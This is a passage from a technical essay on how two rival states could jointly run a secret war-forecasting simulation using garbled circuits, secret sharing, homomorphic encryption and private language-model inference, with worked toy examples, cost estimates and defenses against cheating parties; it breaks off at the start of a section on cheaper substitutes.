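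With a fast enough connection, the processors' encryption speed becomes the limit. Liu and colleagues connected two servers directly by cable and adapted a popular garbled-circuit program to use the faster link. With one processor core on each side, it used about 30 gigabits per second, or 117 million AND gates per second. At that rate, the full attrition model would take 34 seconds. They estimate that six or seven cores would fill a 200-gigabit connection, which would cut the time to about five seconds. They tested semi-honest matrix-vector multiplication, so a real war model might run somewhat slower.

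Liu and colleagues argue that rival organizations could build small data centers in the same city block, each with its own staff and guards. A 150-meter cable that carries 200 gigabits per second costs about $500. If the organizations don't trust each other's governments, Liu and colleagues suggest putting the buildings on either side of a shared border. This would probably be excessive for a single war forecast, which an ordinary connection could deliver in minutes, but it would make more sense for models hundreds of times larger.

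Newer kinds of garbling send far less data but need much more computation. *BitGC Made (More) Efficient* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses only 5 bits per AND gate, which would cut the data sent for the attrition model from 128 gigabytes to 2.5. Its fastest version takes two minutes on one core to garble a circuit for AES encryption, which has roughly 6,400 AND gates. At that speed, one core would need more than two years for the model's 4 billion gates. The method might suit two sides with thousands of processors and a very poor connection, but most rivals would do better to send the 128 gigabytes.

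### How a cheat could change the verdict

All these speeds are for semi-honest protocols. If A is malicious, it can put Z1 in the first row of the mountain-pass table, so its attack gets through even when the pass is guarded. Heath's lecture notes, *Authenticated Garbling* (2025), give a similar example in which the garbler turns an AND gate into an OR gate. B can't notice the change, because the encryption that hides A's secrets also hides it.

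Worse, A could garble a different circuit, one that names B as the winner if the pass is unguarded and A as the winner if it is guarded. B would run it, announce the result and unknowingly reveal to A whether the pass is guarded.

Secret sharing is just as easy to corrupt. If the verdict is a single bit that the sides have split with XOR, B can reverse it by flipping its own share before sending it to A. B can do this without knowing anything about A's army, and it learns the true verdict while A believes the false one.

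Rivals have a strong motive for such fraud, since a false verdict could win one of them a province. Even an honest simulation would be hard to rely on, because the losing side could claim that the other had cheated, and nobody could prove otherwise.

### Authentication tags

The best-known defense against cheating in secret sharing is SPDZ, a 2012 protocol named after the initials of its four designers. It attaches a tag to every shared number so that a side can't change its share without getting caught.

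Before the calculation, the sides generate a random key α and each hold a share of it, so neither knows its value. For every number v, they also hold shares of the tag αv. Suppose α is 17 in the earlier example. The tag for the product 35 is 17 × 35 = 595, which leaves a remainder of 90 after division by 101. If B adds 10 to its share of the product, the result becomes 45, and B has to add 17 × 10 to its share of the tag to match. But B doesn't know that α is 17, so it can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. Real systems use much larger numbers, so the chance is negligible.

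The sides can check a published value v without revealing α. Each subtracts v times its share of α from its share of the tag, and the two results must add up to zero. Both sides commit to their results cryptographically before revealing them, since B could otherwise wait for A's result and send whatever number makes the sum zero.

Adding the tags of two numbers gives the tag of their sum, and the multiplication formula also produces a tag for the product. The sides can therefore run the whole simulation, then check the tags in one batch before they release the verdict.

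A tag shows only that nobody has changed a number since the sides tagged it. If the triple was (3, 4, 13) from the start, its tags will be valid and the product will still come out as 36. The sides therefore test each triple before using it, by combining it with a second triple that they then discard. The combination uses a random number that they choose only after both triples are fixed. The result is zero if both triples are correct, and almost never zero if either is wrong. De Viti and colleagues describe several versions of this check, some of which test thousands of triples together.

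### Authenticated garbling

The older defense for garbled circuits is cut-and-choose. A garbles the same circuit many times, B picks some of the copies at random, and A has to reveal everything about them. If they are all correct, B evaluates the rest. De Viti and colleagues note that A has to send about 40 copies to reduce its chance of cheating successfully to about one in a trillion. For the attrition model, that comes to 5 terabytes.

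Checking only the rows that it opens would take B less computation, but it would create a problem that cryptographers call a selective abort. Suppose A knows that it is attacking the pass and fills the second row of the table with invalid data. B opens that row only if the pass is unguarded, so A learns that the pass is unguarded if B complains and stops, and that it is guarded if B carries on.

Authenticated garbling, which three cryptographers introduced in 2017, deals with both problems by having the sides garble the circuit together. They first generate shares of random bits α and β and of the product αβ, much like a Beaver triple. B then sees only the masked inputs x ⊕ α and y ⊕ β, and the sides use the identity

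xy = (x ⊕ α)y ⊕ (y ⊕ β)α ⊕ αβ.

B uses the masked bits to determine which parts of the garbled gate to open. Since A doesn't know the masks, it can't tell which parts B will open for a given y. Every value carries a tag that B can check. If A spoils part of a gate and B opens it, the check fails and B stops. But B was equally likely to open that part whether the pass was guarded or not, so A learns nothing from the failure. If B doesn't open the spoiled part, it has no effect.

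This protection used to take a lot of extra data. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead under Duplex Networks*, compared the main protocols:

| Protocol | Total bits per AND gate | Attrition model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-gates, semi-honest | 256 | 128 GB |
| Authenticated garbling, 2018 design | 1,038 | 519 GB |
| Authenticated garbling, 2022 design | 581 | 291 GB |
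| Cui and colleagues | 300 | 150 GB |

The 2018 figure includes later improvements in how the sides prepare their random bits. Cui and colleagues also have a version that sends only 2% more than half-gates in each direction, so on a connection that carries traffic both ways at once, it should take hardly longer to transmit than the semi-honest protocol. Cui and colleagues knew of no way to add authentication to the 25-byte gates of the three-halves method.

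*Authenticated Garbling with Tensor Gates* (Khambhati, Vural and colleagues, 2025) further reduced the data needed for multiplications by handling many bits together instead of building everything from single AND gates. Its protocols speed up both ordinary and matrix multiplication, so they would suit the attrition model well.

Besides exchanging data, the sides have to compute and check the tags. The slowdown will vary with the hardware and the connection, but even the 130-fold slowdown in the satellite experiment by Brandon and colleagues would increase the attrition model's running time from 34 seconds to only about 75 minutes. Two powers therefore have little reason to settle for the semi-honest version.

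They would also want a protocol that outsiders had examined, since neither would trust one the other had designed. NIST, the US standards agency, has asked for methods of splitting cryptographic operations among several parties, and fourteen cryptographers are preparing a set of protocols for it. According to *MiniMPC* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the protocols will evaluate any Boolean circuit and remain secure even if all but one of the parties are corrupt.

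### Helper servers

A third party can make secret sharing much more efficient. The simplest kind is a dealer, which makes the triples and gives each side its shares. The dealer never sees the inputs, and it can go offline before the simulation starts. Some of the fastest systems for running AI models privately rely on a dealer. In *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), for instance, a dealer prepares random material for two servers, which then process a user's request without seeing it. The design is secure only if both servers follow the protocol and don't collude.

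If the dealer colludes with B, B can learn every number that A multiplies. In the earlier example, the sides published x − a = 4. If the dealer tells B that a is 3, B can work out that x is 7. A could not detect the collusion from the messages.

The helper can also take part in the computation. In a common three-party design, the parties split x into three pieces, x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and each party holds a different two of them. They do the same with y. The product xy then has nine terms, such as x₁y₂, and each party computes three of them from the pieces it holds, which removes the need for triples. Each party then adds randomness to its result and passes it on, so that everyone again holds two of the three pieces, this time of xy. One corrupt party learns nothing from its pieces, and there are low-overhead ways to catch it if it cheats. An honest majority can also make sure that both sides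 get the verdict, which two parties can't generally do alone.

But any two parties hold all three pieces between them. If A, B and a helper run the protocol, B needs only the helper's pieces to read A's plans. The sides could instead have three outside servers run it, as the satellite operators in ShareSat do, but anyone who controls two of them can read everything. The servers also need different owners and buildings. Liu and colleagues point out that if they are all in one cloud company's data center, a single dishonest employee could look into the memory of each.

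Liu and colleagues think large cloud companies would be unlikely to collude, because they would probably lose more from the damage to their reputations than they would gain from the stolen data. This is plausible for medical records or bank transactions but much less convincing for war plans, because a government could offer a company far more than its reputation is worth, order it to hand over the data, or break into its servers. Using more servers, spread over several countries, would make it harder for a government to get the data but would slow the computation.

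The two parties can't keep the full savings from using a helper unless they trust it not to collude. Suppose a protocol protected A even if the helper and B colluded. B could then run the helper's part on its own computers, and A would be just as safe. The result would be an ordinary two-party protocol with the same total amount of work.

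## Homomorphic encryption and who holds the key

With garbled circuits and secret sharing, the data two rivals exchange grows with the size of the war model. Homomorphic encryption removes most of that traffic. Each side encrypts its input once, a computer runs the whole model on the encrypted data, and the sides decrypt only the verdict. But the computer has to do far more work for each gate, and the sides have to decide who holds the key.

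### A toy scheme with ordinary integers

The scheme that van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2009), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, introduced is simple enough to try by hand. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, the owner of the key picks random whole numbers r and q and computes

c = m + 2r + pq.

To decrypt, the owner divides c by p and looks at the remainder, m + 2r, which is odd if m is 1 and even if m is 0.

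Suppose p is 1001. Then 5012 = 1 + 2·3 + 1001·5 and 7012 = 1 + 2·2 + 1001·7 are both encryptions of 1. Someone who has only these two numbers can still calculate with the bits inside them:

| Operation | Result | Remainder after division by 1001 | Decrypts to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5012 + 7012 | 12,024 | 12 | 0 |
| 5012 × 7012 | 35,144,144 | 35 | 1 |

Adding the encrypted numbers gives the XOR of the two bits, and multiplying them gives the AND, which covers both kinds of gate in the war model's circuit.

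The other side can encrypt its own data without knowing p. The owner publishes a list of encryptions of 0, such as 3007 and 8010, and the other side adds a random selection of them to its bit. If its bit is 1 and it picks both, the sum is 11018, which leaves a remainder of 7 and so decrypts to 1.

Cryptographers call the remainder noise. Without it, all encryptions of 0 would be multiples of p, and anyone could find p by computing their greatest common divisor. Nobody knows an efficient way to find p when the noise is present, as long as the numbers are large enough. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* suggests sizes that depend on a security parameter. If that parameter is 128, the encryption of a single bit is about 4 gigabytes. Modern schemes rely on related problems about lattices and fit thousands of numbers into a ciphertext of about a megabyte.

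### Noise and bootstrapping

Every operation makes the noise grow. In the example, it starts at 7 and 5 and rises to 12 after the addition and to 35 after the multiplication. Decryption works only while the noise is less than half of p, here 500 or less. If the computer multiplies the last result by itself, the noise becomes 1,225. Dividing by 1001 then leaves a remainder of 224, which is even, so the answer decrypts to 0 even though 1 AND 1 is 1.

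A larger p leaves more room for noise, but each layer of multiplications doubles its number of digits. With Gentry's suggested sizes and a parameter of 128, the scheme handles about six layers. The random attrition model needs at least a hundred layers, one for each step of the war.

Gentry's solution, bootstrapping, made the first fully homomorphic scheme possible in 2009. Decryption removes noise because it produces a clean bit. The computer running the simulation must not have the key, but it can have an encrypted copy. It runs decryption as a circuit on the noisy ciphertext and the encrypted key. The output is a new encryption of the same bit, and its noise comes only from running the decryption circuit.

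Gentry compares this to making jewelry inside a locked glovebox whose gloves stiffen after a minute. The worker puts the box inside a second box that already contains the key to the first, unlocks the first box there and continues working with the second box's gloves.

Bootstrapping works only if the scheme can evaluate its own decryption circuit plus at least one more gate. The integer scheme narrowly fails this test because dividing by the secret key p takes too many layers of gates. Gentry solves this by publishing a long list of numbers, a secret few of which add up to roughly 1/p, so that decryption only has to add those few together. Security then also depends on the assumption that nobody can work out which numbers those are.

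Another assumption is that it's safe to encrypt a key under itself. Gentry knew of no attack that exploits this in the integer scheme, but it's hard to prove that the practice is secure. The alternative is a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, but the chain must be as long as the circuit is deep. Since two rivals agree on a fixed circuit, they know its depth in advance and could use a chain if they were willing to store the extra keys.

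### Choosing a scheme for the war model

Three main families of schemes are in use today:

| Family | What it computes with | Good for | Bad for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFV and BGV | Exact whole numbers, thousands at a time | Counting units and checking totals | Comparisons |
| CKKS | Approximate decimals, thousands at a time | Many random runs of the same war | Comparisons and exact answers |
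| TFHE | Bits and very small numbers, with bootstrapping at nearly every gate | Comparisons, branches and small tables | Large amounts of arithmetic |

TFHE would suit the Colonel Blotto game, which is mostly comparisons. On one core of an ordinary processor, each gate takes around ten milliseconds, so the whole game would take a few seconds. At that speed, the attrition model's 4 billion AND gates would take about 15 months. In TFHE, XOR gates take about as long as AND gates, unlike in a garbled circuit.

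CKKS would handle the attrition model much better. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) reports that one CKKS ciphertext can hold about 32,000 numbers. All 10,000 runs of the war therefore fit in one ciphertext, and one multiplication of ciphertexts does the same step in every run. This reduces the model's 4 million multiplications to 400.

The hard part is keeping a destroyed army's strength from going below zero. This takes only a small part of the circuit of AND gates, but CKKS can only add and multiply, so it has to approximate the sharp cut-off with a long polynomial. Doing that at every step of the simulation would probably take most of the running time and require hundreds of bootstrappings. As a rough guess, the whole model would take hours on an ordinary processor and minutes on a graphics processor (GPU). *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability,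 Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) describes the same reversal in private AI models, where encryption makes the normally minor nonlinear steps the most demanding ones.

### If one side holds the key

In the simplest arrangement, A holds the key. A encrypts its input and sends it to B, B runs the model on A's encrypted data and its own, and A decrypts the verdict. Private AI services often work this way, with the customer as A and the company as B. B must never release its own input encrypted under A's key, because A could decrypt it. This rules out having a third party run the model on both sides' encrypted data.

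Even if B keeps its input on its own machine, the noise in the answer can reveal it. Suppose the circuit computes the AND of A's bit, which is 0, and B's bit, which is 1. A's ciphertext is 4010, with noise 6, and B's is 7012, with noise 5. The result has noise 30 and decrypts to 0. A should learn nothing about B's bit, because the answer would be 0 either way. But A knows p, so it can calculate the result's noise, divide it by its own 6 and get 5. This is odd, so B's bit must be 1.

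B can prevent this by adding a large random even number to the result before sending it back. The total noise must stay below half of p, so the sides need to choose a larger p from the start.

### Splitting the key

Threshold encryption splits the decryption key between the two sides, so neither can decrypt anything alone. A and B each generate a secret share, and the decryption key is the sum of the two. They combine disguised versions of their shares into one public key, which both use to encrypt their inputs.

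In most modern schemes, a ciphertext is a pair (c₀, c₁), and decryption computes c₀ + c₁s, where s is the key, to get a scaled-up message plus some noise. As a small example, suppose all numbers are remainders after division by 1000 and the message is a digit scaled up by 100. A's share of the key is 300 and B's is 45, so s is 345. The ciphertext (188, 7) decrypts to 188 + 7·345 = 2,603, which leaves a remainder of 603. Rounding to the nearest hundred gives 600, so the message is 6, which could stand for a 0.6 chance that A wins.

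To decrypt together, A computes 7·300 and gets 100, while B computes 7·45 and gets 315. They exchange these partial decryptions and add them to 188, which gives 603 again.

But B can now calculate A's share. Since 7·143 = 1001, which leaves a remainder of 1, multiplying by 143 undoes multiplying by 7. B multiplies A's 100 by 143 and gets 14,300, which leaves a remainder of 300, A's share. B then has the whole key and can read everything A encrypted.

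Each side therefore adds random noise to its partial decryption. If A adds 12 and B subtracts 9, they exchange 112 and 306, and the total is 606, which still rounds to 6. B's trick now gives 16 instead of 300. In this tiny example B could try every plausible amount of noise, but in a real scheme each share has thousands of coefficients, which makes far too many combinations to try.

A little noise is enough to hide the shares, but the sides must add far more because both see the total before rounding, and the total includes the ciphertext's own noise (the 3 in 603). That noise depends on the key and on the random numbers the sides used for encryption, some of which B chose. An attacker who can isolate this noise can recover the key with linear algebra. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González,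 2026) follows a guideline under which the added noise is typically 2⁶⁴ times as large as the ciphertext's own. This takes up about 64 bits of every coefficient, more than a quarter of the 240 bits in one of the paper's examples, and the larger coefficients slow down every operation.

Researchers have proposed ways to avoid this. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) suggests replacing the old noise with fresh noise, but this works better for averages than for general programs. Another scheme rounds the total inside a small MPC protocol, so nobody sees the noise. Cini, Guimarães and colleagues object in *Tulva* (2026) that this requires all the key holders to be online together, but two rivals waiting for a verdict would be online anyway.

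Tulva lets key holders decrypt at different times. When there are 512 key holders and any 16 can decrypt together, each takes 3.7 milliseconds to do its part, after half a second of public preparation. Joint decryption is a tiny part of the total running time. But Tulva relies on a trusted dealer to create the key and hand out the shares, and two rivals don't have one. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues describe a method in which each side generates its own share, so no dealer is needed.

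Another option is multi-key encryption, in which each side encrypts under its own key and decrypting the result requires both keys. The sides do not need to set up a joint key before encrypting, but the ciphertexts are usually larger and the computation slower. Rivals who have already negotiated a whole war model could easily set up a joint key too, so they would probably prefer the threshold version.

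### Leaks from approximate answers

CKKS has a particular weakness because it leaves the noise in the answer as a small error. A forecast might come out as 0.600137 when the exact result is 0.6. Anyone who knows the exact result can subtract it and study the noise. Rounding the forecast before publishing it helps against outsiders, but A and B have already seen the unrounded number.

In 2024, two research teams showed that exact schemes such as BFV, BGV and TFHE can also leak if decryption sometimes fails. Cryptographers had long thought these schemes were immune because they round the noise away. The attacker pushes the noise close to the limit and checks whether the answer comes out wrong, which reveals roughly how large the noise was. According to Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, the teams used this to recover keys from several widely used software libraries, and threshold schemes were especially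 vulnerable.

The sides can defend themselves by making failures extremely unlikely and by adding enough noise to each partial decryption. They can reduce some of the overhead by choosing the amount of noise for their particular circuit instead of for every circuit the scheme could run. This is safe only if both sides run the agreed circuit.

### Checking that the right program ran

Suppose B alone runs the model and sends A a ciphertext that is supposed to contain the verdict. B could skip the simulation and send any other ciphertext instead, such as the encrypted bit that records whether A plans to attack through the mountain pass. If A helps to decrypt that bit, B learns A's plan.

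A simple defense for two powers is for both to run the model. With a shared key, both sides' encrypted inputs can be public, and so can the encrypted random numbers that represent luck in battle. (Each side supplies a list of random bits, and the circuit XORs the two lists so that neither controls the random numbers.) Running the circuit requires no secrets, and the sides can fix every detail of the calculation in advance, so both should get exactly the same ciphertext. Each then helps to decrypt only the ciphertext it computed itself. This doubles the computing bill, which the two powers could probably afford.

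If one side can't run the model, the other could supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the right program. Such proofs are quick to check but extremely slow to make. In 2024, Louis Tremblay Thibault and Michael Walter proved that a computer had correctly performed one TFHE bootstrapping. Making the proof took about 20 minutes on a large cloud server, roughly 100,000 times as long as the bootstrapping itself. Even if proofs were a thousand times faster to make, proving billions of gates this way would still be impractical.

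Running the model twice doesn't remove the need for each side to prove that it encrypted its input and computed its partial decryption properly. Without these proofs, B could encrypt its input with far too much noise to cause a failure that reveals information. B could also falsify the verdict, as it could with secret sharing. In the small example, it would do this by adding 100 to its partial decryption. Encryption and partial decryption are small computations, so proving them takes much less work than proving the whole model.

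### Less traffic, more computation

A ciphertext of the size Morona-Mínguez and colleagues use is about a megabyte and holds thousands of numbers, so a list of 1,000 units with a few fields each would fit into one or two ciphertexts. The sides also have to exchange keys for multiplication and bootstrapping, which can run to gigabytes, but only once. Running the attrition model as a garbled circuit requires sending 128 gigabytes every time. Homomorphic encryption also needs only a few messages, so the delay on a connection between continents would hardly matter.

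Kun, an engineer at Google, measured how much homomorphic encryption slows down a small neural network that detects credit card fraud. On one thread of an ordinary processor, the network took about 2 seconds on encrypted data and 0.5 milliseconds on unencrypted data, so encryption made it about 4,000 times slower. This was an easy case, because the network is small enough not to need bootstrapping. Larger models took between 30 seconds and 20 minutes and needed 60 to 90 gigabytes of memory.

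Encrypted models run much faster on GPUs. One of those larger models, which recommends products, takes five minutes on a CPU, but Kun's colleagues ran it in about half a second on a single GPU. That is still about 50 times slower than the unencrypted version, which takes 10 milliseconds on a CPU and would be faster on a GPU. Language models remain far slower. In *FESC*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) needed 77 minutes to process 2,048 tokens with a small language model, even after moving part of the work to MPC.

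Specialized chips could narrow the gap further. The *DPRIVE* program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, aims to make encrypted computing at most ten times slower than unencrypted computing. DARPA picked four teams, led by Duality Technologies, Galois, SRI International and Intel, to build the hardware (DARPA, 2021).

Intel demonstrated a working chip, Heracles, in early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that the chip is between 1,074 and 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor at seven basic operations. It supports BGV, BFV and CKKS. If a whole program ran 1,074 times faster, Kun's fraud detector would take about 2 milliseconds, four times as long as without encryption. Real programs would probably gain less, because they also have to move large amounts of data and key material.

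There is no direct equivalent of Heracles for TFHE, but *YATA* (Matsuoka and Sato, 2026) presents a manufactured chip for the most demanding part of TFHE's bootstrapping. Matsuoka and Sato found the main limit was how fast the chip could read the bootstrapping key from memory, so they compressed the key.

Many of the high speeds reported in earlier research came from simulated designs. *Medha* (2022) warned that such estimates might change greatly once someone built the hardware, and identified only one custom chip for homomorphic encryption that had been manufactured by then. That chip's designers doubted that F1, a well-known simulated design, could be built as described. Rivals who need an answer soon should therefore plan around GPUs, which they can already buy.

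A and B would not have to trust the hardware's manufacturer to keep their secrets. A GPU or accelerator that runs the model handles only encrypted data, so even a chip that B had designed to spy on A could not read A's data. The chip could still produce a wrong answer, but A would notice when that answer didn't match the result from A's own machines.

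## The cost when the simulation contains AI models

In the attrition model, every war continues until one army has no units left. Real wars usually end earlier, when one side decides to stop. That decision depends on how its leaders interpret their losses and whether they think the enemy is bluffing. Two rivals can only guess how human leaders would decide, but an AI agent can enter a copy of itself into the simulation, which runs the copy at every turn to compute what the agent would do.

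That copy is a very sensitive input, because if B had A's model, B could try millions of attacks on it and keep the one it handles worst. A therefore has to hide its model's parameters, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. The text the model reads and writes must also stay hidden from both sides, because it depends on both sides' secrets. A can't even see its own agent's orders during the simulation, since an order to retreat from the north would reveal that B is strong there.

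Running such models takes far more computation than any of the earlier examples. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes roughly one multiplication per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 70 billion multiplications per token, while the full attrition model needs 4 million for all 10,000 runs. Generating a single token with a garbled circuit would take about 2.2 million gigabytes of data.

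Secret sharing avoids most of this traffic. The sides can publish a masked version of the parameters once. For each later multiplication, they exchange only the masked values that the parameters are multiplied by, which are far fewer.

### Softmax, activation functions and normalization

Most language models are Transformers. A Transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through dozens of similar layers, which mostly multiply these lists by large matrices of parameters. Between the multiplications come three smaller steps:

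| Step | What it does | Why it is hard to do privately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | Turns a list of scores z into positive weights that add up to 1, using e^zᵢ / Σ e^zⱼ | Needs exponentials, a division and usually a search for the largest score |
| Activation function, such as GELU | Gives roughly 0 for very negative x and roughly x for very positive x, with a smooth bend between | Needs comparisons to find which part of the curve applies |
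| Normalization | Subtracts the average from each number and divides by the standard deviation | Needs the inverse of a square root |

On an ordinary computer, these steps take little time compared with the matrix multiplications. In MPC, the comparisons work on single bits while the matrix multiplications work on whole numbers, so the sides have to convert between the two and exchange several rounds of messages. CKKS has to approximate each step with long polynomials, as it does for the cut-off in the attrition model, and this requires frequent bootstrapping. According to Das and colleagues, GELU is the worst step for MPC because of the data the sides have to send, while normalization is the worst for homomorphic encryption because its inverse square root needs so many multiplications in a row.

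Designers can speed up these steps by studying which numbers occur in them. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* uses regularities in language models' extreme values to narrow the range each protocol has to cover. This makes softmax more than five times as fast, and one common activation function and one type of normalization about twice as fast.

### FuseFSS: 128 tokens in three seconds

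Ma and colleagues speed up the same steps with function secret sharing, which replaces many of the messages with keys that a dealer prepares in advance. Suppose the sides hold shares of x = 7 and need to compute whether x is below 50 without either side learning the answer. The dealer has picked a random mask, r = 30, and given each side a share of it and a key. Each side adds its shares of x and r, and the two sides combine their sums to reveal x + r = 37. Each side then evaluates its key on 37 and gets a random-looking bit, and the XOR of the two bits is the answer. Neither side can work out r from its own key. Like a Beaver triple, each key works only once.

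Ma and colleagues tested their system, FuseFSS, on BERT-large, a 2018 model with about 340 million parameters that classifies text rather than generating it. With one GPU on each side, processing 128 tokens took 3.0 seconds. Each side sent 2.4 gigabytes, and the computation used up 37 gigabytes of keys, which took 2.5 seconds to make. It needs so many keys because it applies GELU about 12.6 million times and computes about 6.3 million exponentials for softmax. Ma and colleagues estimate that the same computation would take 8.5 seconds on a typical local network and 23 seconds over a long-distance connection.

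The private version's accuracy was within a quarter of a percentage point of the ordinary version's on four standard tests. But FuseFSS protects only against semi-honest servers, and it assumes that the model's parameters are public. Two rivals would have to secret-share their parameters too, which makes the matrix multiplications slower.

### Sixty-two systems and one fair comparison

BERT-large is about 3,000 times smaller than a model with a trillion parameters, a size the largest public models had reached by 2025. Das and colleagues collected 62 systems for running Transformers privately, published between 2022 and July 2026. With two exceptions, the largest model that any of them ran had 13 billion parameters, a size SIGMA reached in 2024. One exception ran a model with 16.4 billion parameters, but that model uses only 2.8 billion of them for any given token. The other ran a 70-billion-parameter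 model but encrypted only part of it.

Das and colleagues also checked whether the published results could be compared fairly. They put all 1,891 pairs of systems through eight tests, such as whether both systems hide the same data, assume the same kind of cheating and count the same work. In 395 pairs the systems ran the same type of model, but only one pair passed all eight tests. It passed because the designers of one system had rebuilt the other, and even those two papers differ on whether they count the user's preparation time. Better cryptography contributed to the reported gains in 49 of the 62 papers, but every paper also changed something else, such as the model, the hardware or the way it counted work. Two rivals therefore can't pick a system by its published time and would have to test the candidates on their own simulation.

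Das and colleagues then estimated how long larger models would take by extending each system's published results:

| System | Outside help | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIGMA (function secret sharing) | A dealer | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Puma (secret sharing) | A third party | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
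| BumbleBee (homomorphic encryption and MPC) | None | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS (homomorphic encryption) | None | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

An unencrypted 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token on one machine, so the private versions are 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. NEXUS can process 32 texts together in about the time it takes to process one, which lowers the average to 7.6 minutes per token for the 70-billion-parameter model and 44 minutes for the 405-billion-parameter model.

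SIGMA's reported times exclude the time spent on its keys. A 70-billion-parameter model would use up about 1.4 terabytes of keys per token, and a 405-billion-parameter model about 4.9 terabytes. Sending 1.4 terabytes takes 20 minutes on the fast local network that Das and colleagues assume, ten times as long as the computation. It would take about a minute over the 200-gigabit cables that Liu and colleagues propose for neighboring data centers.

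These projections are more reliable as orders of magnitude than as exact times. When Das and colleagues used SIGMA's results for smaller models to predict its time for a model with 13 billion parameters, they were off by less than 8%. But a model with 405 billion parameters is 31 times the size of the largest model in the data, and scaling up that far could introduce a new bottleneck, such as running out of memory.

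Homomorphic encryption has become faster since the review. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running an 8-billion-parameter model on 128 encrypted tokens in 94.5 seconds on one GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight. On four older GPUs it took 59 seconds, compared with the review's figure of 28 minutes for NEXUS with a model of similar size on the same kind of hardware. The two tests differ in several ways, but a gap this large probably reflects real progress.

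### Writing text that nobody can read

A study by You et al. measured how long a model takes to process a prompt. Generating an answer is slower, because the model can process all the prompt's tokens together but has to generate the answer one token at a time. Most private systems also rely on a customer to decrypt the model's scores after each step, pick the next token, encrypt it and send it back. In a war simulation, nobody can be allowed to play that role, since the tokens reveal how the simulated war is going.

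In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) built a system that keeps the whole process encrypted. At each step, it computes an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token. It multiplies this list by the table of numbers for each token and adds the result to the encrypted text. Each step processes the entire vocabulary, so it doesn't reveal the chosen token to the computer running it.

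GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, took 77 minutes to process a short prompt and then 544 seconds on one GPU to generate each new token. Most of the time per token went to 1,072 bootstrappings of 0.37 seconds each. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Kanpak and Unat project 15,668 bootstrappings per token, which alone would take 1.6 hours.

The approximations can also change what the model writes. When two tokens had almost equal scores, the encrypted version sometimes picked the wrong one. In tests of a very small model at 13 prompt lengths, it got the first new token wrong at one length. A single wrong token could turn "hold" into "retreat", though such errors would partly cancel out over many simulated wars.

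Some systems run much larger models by encrypting less. *Maverick* (2026) lets a weak computer check and use a model of roughly 400 billion parameters on somebody else's server, but the server sends back the result of every matrix multiplication. If A received such results from a simulated war, it could work out what B was doing. Shuffling the results first doesn't solve the problem, since Das and colleagues cite an attack that recovered a model's parameters despite the shuffling.

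### Protection against cheating

Of the 62 systems in the review, 55 assume that all parties are semi-honest, and only four protect against malicious parties. This protection can add little time if there is a third party that colludes with neither side. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) ran BERT and GPT-2 with malicious security among three parties about as fast as leading semi-honest systems, not counting preparation time.

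*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "performance collapse" when earlier maliciously secure protocols run large models. Its system is up to 18.9 times faster than earlier ones and sends up to 103 times less data. These comparisons are with other maliciously secure protocols, so they don't show how much slower the system is than a semi-honest one.

Brandon and colleagues measured a 130-fold slowdown in their satellite experiment. With the same slowdown, a token that takes one minute to generate would take more than two hours. Newer protocols would probably do much better, but nobody has yet run a 70-billion-parameter model with full protection even against semi-honest parties.

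### A thousand campaigns

Suppose two rivals want to simulate 1,000 campaigns, each with 50 decisions, and their models write 200 tokens for each decision. That makes 10 million tokens. At one minute per token, which is about twice as fast as the fastest projection for a 70-billion-parameter model, generating them one after another would take 19 years. Running all the campaigns at the same time on separate machines would take about a week.

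Adding machines would not shorten that week, because each decision in a campaign depends on the ones before it. Running only a hundred campaigns would take just as long, but it would need only a tenth of the hardware and, as in the attrition model, would be accurate enough.

Protocols that use neither a dealer nor a third party take far longer. At BumbleBee's projected 2.3 hours per token, a single campaign would take 2.6 years. NEXUS could run 32 campaigns at once, but each token would take four hours, so all 32 would finish after 4.6 years. Sealed hardware, which runs models at close to normal speed, would finish a campaign in minutes.

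One minute per token and 200 tokens per decision are both optimistic. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they act, and 2,000 tokens per decision would increase the running time from one week to ten. The campaign's history also grows to 10,000 tokens by the end. Zhu and colleagues point out that the work needed for encrypted attention, the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another, grows with the square of the text's length. Attention over 10,000 tokens therefore takes about 6,000 times as much work as over the 128 tokens in the FuseFSS test.

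Money would be easier to find than time. If each campaign needs 16 GPUs that rent for $3 an hour each, running 1,000 campaigns for a week would cost about $8 million. In the earlier example, war would cost the two sides a combined 40% of the prize. If the simulation lowered the chance of war by ten percentage points, it would save them 4% of the prize on average, so it would pay for itself if the prize were worth more than $200 million. If the simulation cost a hundred times as much, the threshold would be $20 billion, and states have fought over prizes worth far more than that.

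In a crisis, however, armies move within a week, so the inputs go out of date, and a side that sees an advantage in striking first may not wait that long. The rivals would do better to run the simulation in peacetime and repeat it as their forces change.

### Cheaper substitutes

The rivals could also replace their agents with something simpler. The times below are for semi-honest protocols over fast local connections:

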